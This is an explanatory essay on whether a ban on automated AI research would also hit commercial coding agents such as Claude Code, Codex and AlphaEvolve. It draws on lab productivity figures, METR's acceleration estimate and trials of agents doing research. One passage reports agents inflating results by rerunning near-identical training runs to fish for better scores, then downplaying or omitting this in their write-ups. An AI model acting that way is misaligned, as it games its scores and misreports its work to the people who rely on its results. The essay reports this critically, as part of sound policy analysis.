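# Commercial coding agents and automated AI research: can one be banned without the other?

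## Coding agents, AI research and the argument that they are one capability

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read, write, run and test software over many steps toward a goal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell such agents under the names Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity. Software developers in many industries use them, and so do the AI companies' own staff, who build new AI models with them. Building new models is part of AI research: the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. (The usual abbreviation in the field is AI R&D.)

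Some people want to ban or slow automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work with little human direction. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, until people can no longer follow or correct the process. Others object that a ban would also affect the commercial frontier, the most capable AI models and agents that customers can buy. They argue that an agent good enough for a bank's software team is also good enough to work in an AI lab. Weighing that objection requires knowing what coding agents do and how much of an AI lab's work is similar.

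### One job, from instruction to tested code

A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold. A computer uses the model's learned numbers, called weights, to turn one piece of text into another. On its own, the model can write code but cannot run it. The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts, tests and task structure around the model that turns it into an agent.

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives the request "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as its example of a beginner's task. The scaffold passes that sentence to the model with a list of available tools. The model might first produce a command to search the project for the word "export". The scaffold runs the search and returns the matching lines as new text, and the model then produces a command to open two of the files. Next, it writes a short test that presses the button in a simulated page. The test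 fails, which confirms the fault. The model edits the line that seems to be causing it, then runs the new test and the project's older ones. If an older test now breaks, the scaffold returns the error message and the model tries a different edit. Once all the tests pass, the developer reads the change and accepts or rejects it.

SWE-bench, a standard test of this skill, gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and checks whether its fixes pass the projects' own tests. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026.

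The same loop works on an AI lab's own systems. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the computer runs that produce models. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take people two to three days. The method was not specific to AI research, since Claude read, guessed, ran something and looked at the output, as it would have done for the export button.

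### What the work of AI research consists of

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. Its definition of AI research is close to the one above and includes data collection, new training procedures, better hardware and new tools for models to use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts safety and security research, so a ban based on its definition would stop agents from doing that work too.

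"Automation" has a loose meaning in this literature. Toner and colleagues apply the word to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and they deliberately don't specify where helping a researcher ends and replacing one begins. That broad definition suits a study of trends, but a ban that used it would cover a chatbot that corrects a typo in a training script. The narrower sense, in which AI does most of the work under little direction, is therefore the one that matters for a prohibition.

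The work at a large lab divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the work | What it involves | Is it software engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | Collecting, cleaning and generating the material a model learns from | Yes |
| Training code | Writing and debugging the programs that adjust a model's weights | Yes |
| Chip-level code ("kernels") | Making operations such as matrix multiplication run faster on a particular chip | Yes |
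| Running experiments | Launching runs across many machines, watching for failures, repairing them | Mostly |
| Evaluations | Building and running tests of what a model can do | Mostly; deciding what is worth measuring is not |
| Choosing questions | Proposing hypotheses, ranking ideas, dividing compute (processing power) among them | No |
| Reading results | Deciding what a surprising result means and whether to trust it | Partly; software can plot and sort, but the verdict is a matter of judgement |

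The last two rows call for research judgement, which many researchers call "taste". It means choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Its boundary is unclear, and an afternoon's work on one experiment can fall on both sides. Toner and colleagues assign the design of experiments to research scientists, whereas Chan and colleagues count writing code, debugging it and generating datasets as part of experiment design.

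Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Most of the measured progress is therefore in the part of AI research that most resembles ordinary programming.

### The argument

The case against a separable ban has three premises and a conclusion:

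1. Most of the work of AI research is software work.
2. Commercial coding agents do software work.
3. The same model, in the same scaffold, serves both the customer and the AI lab.
4. So a rule that removes automated AI research also removes or restricts commercial coding agents.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the fullest defence of the first premise. In his account, AI advances mainly through a cycle in which researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), come years apart. The rest is "meat and potatoes" engineering, and researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, makes the same case in nearly the same terms, so the two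 accounts should not count as independent evidence. Toner and colleagues found little data on how AI researchers spend their time. Engineering plausibly takes up most of their hours, but it is much less certain that it makes up most of the hours that matter.

Hardly anyone disputes that commercial agents do software work, since companies sell them for that purpose. Chan and colleagues name Codex, Antigravity and Claude Code as products that focus on automating software engineering, which they call "a key component of AI R&D".

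The same agent can serve both commercial coding and AI research. OpenAI has described using Codex to monitor and debug the training run of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then released as a coding product (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). Staff and customers do not always use the same version, however. Toner and colleagues note that AI company staff often work with a new model before customers can buy it, and OpenAI's team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. There is also some evidence that research does not need a specialised system. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* reports that papers Claude Code produced on a $200 subscription scored 5.45 on average, against 5.06 for FARS, a purpose-built research system with a budget of $186,000. An AI reviewer gave the scores, so they are a rough guide to quality, but they suggest that a general coding agent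 with a thin scaffold can do what a specialised one does.

The dispute is older than these products. In 2024 the plan *A Narrow Path* proposed that no AI should improve other AIs. One reader replied that such a rule would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan's defenders answered that the rule covered only "found" systems, meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a human programmer. The reply was that optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT, so the definition would cover nearly every useful AI system.

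### Two conclusions that people confuse

"You cannot ban one without the other" can mean two quite different things.

The premises show that software skill is a large part of AI research. They do not support the stronger conclusion that the two capabilities are identical, so that any agent able to do commercial software work can also do AI research, and the reverse. An agent might have the software skill but lack other abilities that the research requires. IFP, a US think tank, notes that models of research automation usually require two abilities, software engineering and research taste. Agents are visibly stronger at the first. Anthropic reports large gaps in its own model's judgement about which goals to pursue, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck.

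In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes the gap to how models are trained. Much recent progress in coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that lead to answers a program can confirm as correct. Code suits this method because tests run automatically. There is no such test for whether a research question was worth asking, so skill at coding need not carry over to research. Anthropic replies that models may lack research taste only for a while, as they have lacked other abilities they later acquired. This forecast may prove right, but the strong conclusion holds only if the two capabilities are identical now.

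On the weak conclusion, the two capabilities may differ, but they overlap so much that no rule can be enforced on one alone. A request to make a training script run faster could come from a hospital building a scan reader, a student, or a lab working on its next frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time), and the code may be identical in all three cases. Kernels are even harder to classify because, as Clark points out, efficient ones make it cheaper both to train a model and to run it afterwards, so the same code speeds up research and lowers the cost of serving customers. Export officials face this kind of difficulty with dual-use goods, which have civilian uses as well as uses that a government wants to restrict. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because anyone can download their weights and run them without a seller who could see the request.

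Refuting the strong conclusion does not refute the weak one, because two abilities can differ in principle and still be impossible for an inspector to tell apart. Nor does the strong conclusion imply the weak one. Even if the capabilities were identical, a government that could see inside AI labs might restrict what happens there and leave everyone else alone. Trials of how well agents do research therefore bear mainly on the strong conclusion. The weak one is about rules and inspectors, and a single workable rule would refute it.

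### A break with the past, or better tools

People also disagree about what a ban would stop. Toner and colleagues describe two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as the first stage of a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, when he predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Others see it as another improvement in software tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

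Both camps can accept that most AI research is software work. They part over what happens to the remainder. One picture that the workshop discussed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 90% of the work is automated and that part runs ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up a little over fivefold. Even if the automated part took no time, the overall speedup could not exceed tenfold, because people would still do the last tenth at their old speed. In the related "expanding pie" picture, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people stay central however fast the field moves.

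Those who expect an explosion reject the idea that a fixed share of the work will remain unautomated. They expect an initial gain of perhaps 20% to help produce better models, which take over more of the work, so that the multiplier rises to ten, a hundred and then a thousand as each bottleneck is removed. Toner and colleagues also describe a scenario in which automation keeps spreading, but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

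The workshop's participants could not agree on evidence that would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. The disagreement has continued. Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, while Salvaggio expects a closed loop of similar agents to converge on the same tasks and degrade. Those who expect an explosion can aim a ban at the closed loop, even while agents short of that remain useful helpers, but those who see agents as better tools will find no obvious place where help ends and automation begins.

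### Where a line might go

Proposals for separating the two fall into three groups, and a further proposal does without separation.

A task-based ban would forbid agents from doing certain kinds of work, such as improving the training methods of frontier models, but allow other software work. A company could apply it with a classifier, a program that would sort requests into those a model may answer and those it may not.

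A limit based on autonomy would allow agents to be used in AI research up to a chosen level, defined by how much an agent does without human direction or approval. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may need to decide on mandatory minimum levels of human involvement.

A rule based on where models are used would leave customers' agents alone and restrict internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. IFP would encourage labs to move staff and compute from the riskiest internal automation toward customers and safety work. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026), argued that a lab that wants a slowdown should make sure it cannot use its own best model.

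The alternative is to limit the training of new models for everyone, whatever the models are for. One way is to cap training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, proposes limiting training in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also restrict some research.

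## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their coding products to build AI

A rule on internal use of coding agents would first affect the companies that sell them, because those companies are also heavy users. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their own staff work with agents, and Google has reported savings from an agent that it now sells to cloud customers. Most of these figures come from companies with a product to promote, and they are hard to compare because they measure different things, such as the amount of code or the money spent on agents. An outside evaluator made the only attempt to measure whether using agents is making AI models improve faster.

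### Anthropic: code, staff estimates and repairs

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the shared version it runs) in May 2026. Before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing method misses some of Claude's work and other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

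Who wrote the code is a poor measure of speed, since an engineer might spend as long checking Claude's code as writing it would have taken. Anthropic measures speed in lines of code, and its typical engineer merged eight times as many per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the same multiple but compares against 2021 to 2025, although output had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

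In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a model that staff used before its release, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is also sceptical of the figure, and says that if it were true, it would be a reason to expect very advanced AI much sooner.

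A controlled trial would be better evidence than a poll, but such trials have become hard to run. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in February that its newest data on how much AI speeds up software developers were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speedup too low. METR also could not time tasks reliably when a developer ran several agents at once. The polls, in contrast, probably overstate the speedup.

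The two-hour repair of the crashing training jobs is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, and the time it saved is an estimate. Anthropic also reports that on its most open-ended tasks, which include work of that kind, Claude Code sessions succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Because the grader was also Claude, it may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can temporarily shift the rates.

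### OpenAI: what researchers spend on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described Codex, the coding product OpenAI sells to programmers, as an early version of that researcher, according to *OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher*.

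The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026, about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calculates the spending at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay. At those rates, $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over a working year. Researchers at the 90th percentile spend more than $7,000 a day. Fortune (2026) interprets that gap as a split between a few people who are comfortable directing many agents and a majority who use them sparingly.

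By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. These figures measure how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without finding anything. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautions that its supply of compute had grown too. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

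OpenAI's breakdown by task is more directly relevant to a ban. The company sorted its agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Some teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

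According to the same account, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments on August 7 because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. One week at one company is thin evidence, but it suggests that a rule aimed at a single model inside a lab would mostly move the work to other models.

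### Google: an agent that shortened its own model's training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for designing algorithms (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), is a narrower tool than Claude Code or Codex. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the models build on the best versions in the next round. The method suits problems where a computer can measure success, such as making a program run faster.

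Google first used AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, on its own systems. The agent found a better rule for assigning data-centre jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made one kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. This is a small but literal case of AI improving AI, since Gemini helped speed up its own training. The figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even a large improvement to it could not shorten training by much.

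Google now sells AlphaEvolve to Google Cloud customers, who gained access in July 2026 after a private preview that included companies in logistics, semiconductors, genomics and finance (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). Customers supply a starting program and define how results are scored. According to Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese trade site IT168, the price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. Zhong also mentions large training jobs as a use, since AlphaEvolve can reduce the compute they need without changing the model's design.

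Customers can therefore buy AlphaEvolve and use it as Google used it on Gemini. The product works the same way whether the customer's program plans delivery routes or trains a model.

### METR's attempt to measure the effect on progress

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether models are improving at a faster rate, which lines of code and spending can't show. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

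METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. For its public estimate, METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

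The resulting ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Alternatively, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

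It is harder to establish how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.) Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

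Apart from the redactions, Anthropic's public and private accounts of its progress also differed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document said it was plausible that the company had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A regulator who relied on published reports would have underestimated the acceleration.

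Twice the progress implies a much larger gain in the speed of the researchers themselves, and Cotra works through why. Models improve because training runs use more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double from two units to four only if algorithmic progress triples. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour *L* and on the compute *C* available for experiments. If both matter equally,

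rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*),

and with *C* fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup from internal models at about twelve.

Anthropic used to assume that a given speedup produced much less overall progress. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the speedup it was then seeing. Redwood Research translates this into a speedup of about fortyfold, which it considers far too high. The disagreement matters for METR's conclusion because, if doubling progress took a fortyfold speedup, a twelvefold one could not explain most of what METR measured.

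### Whether the labs use what they sell

The scaffold differs least between the tools the companies use internally and the products they sell. Anthropic's success rates come from Claude Code sessions, and OpenAI links its rising number of experiments to the adoption of Codex, although its researchers also use other tools.

| | Inside the lab | For a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The newest ones, including Mythos Preview and Astra before their release | Released models, sometimes with restrictions |
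| Scaffold | Claude Code or Codex, plus other internal tools | Claude Code or Codex |
| Compute | The lab's own clusters | Whatever the customer rents or owns |
| Code and data | The training code and live training runs of frontier models | The customer's own projects |

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), stresses the first and third rows, writing that AI companies use AI with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. The number is rhetorical, but the companies' head start on models is visible in the data. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

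A lab's head start over its customers in using a new model ends when it releases the model. Customers can then rent the same model in much the same scaffold, unless the seller restricts it, as Anthropic did when it barred Claude Fable 5 from frontier AI development. They still lack a frontier lab's training code and enough chips to use it. An agent can work as an AI researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI largely because of the code and chips available there, which is an argument for a rule based on where agents are used. A rule against using unreleased models for research would also not affect customers, but a lab could avoid it by releasing each model sooner.

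### Faster coding or self-improvement?

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object that all of this is faster coding under human direction, not self-improvement. Much of the labs' own evidence supports them. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Even in Anthropic's controlled experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

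Anthropic agrees that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but argues that research can accelerate without it. If people spend their time on the small share of the work that involves setting directions, and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before. Progress could then compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. Anthropic admits that code review already limits this acceleration, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

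If METR is roughly right, the critics' description is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because progress has about doubled with people still in charge. Human supervision also complicates drafting a ban, since a law against AI research in which agents work with little human direction might not cover what Anthropic and OpenAI do today. To cover it, the law would have to restrict supervised debugging, monitoring and test-writing, which banks also buy coding agents to do.

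## Tests of coding agents on AI research

The labs' figures come from agents working alongside people. Trials that leave an agent alone with a research task give better evidence on whether skill at software carries over to AI research. Agents mostly do well in these trials when they are given a number to improve, such as the time a training run takes. They mostly do badly when they are given only a question and have to work out what would answer it, though several results don't fit this pattern neatly.

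### Trials with a fixed score

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

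The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed. Experts have already tuned a frontier lab's own training code, so it contains much less waste. Comparing models on the same starting code is fairer, and that comparison shows a large improvement. But the skill is ordinary performance engineering, which companies would also pay for to fix problems such as a slow database.

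Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision comes closer to research. It concerns an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores *W* on some task, and the strong model scores *S* after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores *X* after training under the weak one's supervision, the share of the gap recovered is

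(*X* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The efforts compared were unequal, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The most serious caveat is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent searching for a higher score may find a method that works only in the small setting where it searched, but a lab needs methods that work on its largest models.

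An ordinary coding agent can run this kind of search. Fortune (2026) describes autoresearch, a system the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used to have such an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes cut a somewhat larger model's training time by 11%. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, gives the times as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 after. Some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile". When an agent makes hundreds of attempts to improve one score, a few will look good by chance.

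Weco AI applied the same approach to the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another. The system runs the rewritten agent on a set of tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the new version only if its solutions score better on data the agent has not seen. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks.

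This is self-improvement in a limited sense, since the weights of the underlying models never changed. Of two repeat runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four. When the researchers had an evolved agent do the rewriting, they could not tell whether it did better than the human-built one. The experiment shows that an agent can improve an agent, but not that the improved agent speeds up the next round.

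### Time horizon and expenditure horizon

A common gauge of progress toward automated AI research is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that people typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on them and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve has the form

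chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours two years later.

A longer time horizon is mainly evidence of skill at software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the measure is based on software engineering tasks. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, describes them slightly more broadly as "mostly software and research tasks" and notes that they are self-contained. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as the Transformer article reports. But extending the trend to projects that take a researcher months, and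 citing it as proof that agents can nearly automate AI research, assumes that skill at these tasks carries over to such projects, which is the point in dispute.

The METR author gives other reasons for caution. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The horizon also varies by field. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. No one can convert a horizon directly into a research speedup, because the speedup depends on how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it and checking its work.

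METR has proposed a second measure that takes account of costs. This measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on human researchers produce the same improvement. Agents produce more improvement for the money at smaller budgets, and people do at larger ones. The measure assumes that agents find cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while returns to human work last longer. If agents no longer stalled, there might be no budget at which the two were equal. If that were true throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated.

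METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI judge to estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave each agent up to $10,000 to spend over five days on beating a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026.

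GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived rechecking. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Their expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

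The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, a contribution to AI research that was also the sort of software engineering a commercial customer might request.

These gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records for seven optimisation problems, including NanoGPT, and found no clear acceleration. But models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are now on sale, and a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect reportedly beat its human baseline on NanoGPT.

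### Trials where the agent has to find the idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

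On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and after similar running times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used such agents would have to check every result itself.

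Besides lacking ideas, the agents struggled to turn a known idea into a working training method, which is closer to engineering than to research judgement. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still did not match its result. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the result, even though Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

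A larger test from Scale AI suggests that agents are much better at some parts of AI research than at others. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. In each task, the agent gets a working starting point and up to 12 hours on a powerful chip. Its score is the percentage of the gap between the starting point and a theoretical best that it closes on a hidden test. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, in which a language model first learns from huge amounts of text. Agents made more progress on infrastructure and on later stages of training. The theoretical best may be impossible to reach, so a score of 29.7% does not mean that Astra is 30% as good as a person. But Astra and other models also fell short for reasons such as stopping early and testing the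 wrong ideas.

All these tasks have a score, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

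The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents initially proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, then dismissed their own hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

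The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A poor scaffold is less likely to explain the failures, because the researchers repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of them again.

Systems that write whole papers provide more favourable evidence. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an off-the-shelf coding agent instructions for choosing its own question. All five reported runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged them at or near the standard of an academic workshop. But those reviewers read only the papers, and Fujimura had used 13 earlier runs to settle on the research area. Human peer review is not very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, about half of the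 accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review, according to Kirgis and colleagues. A plausible write-up is less likely to impress researchers who have spent months studying the same question.

### Evidence on research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgement on individual decisions, using 129 moments from Claude Code sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

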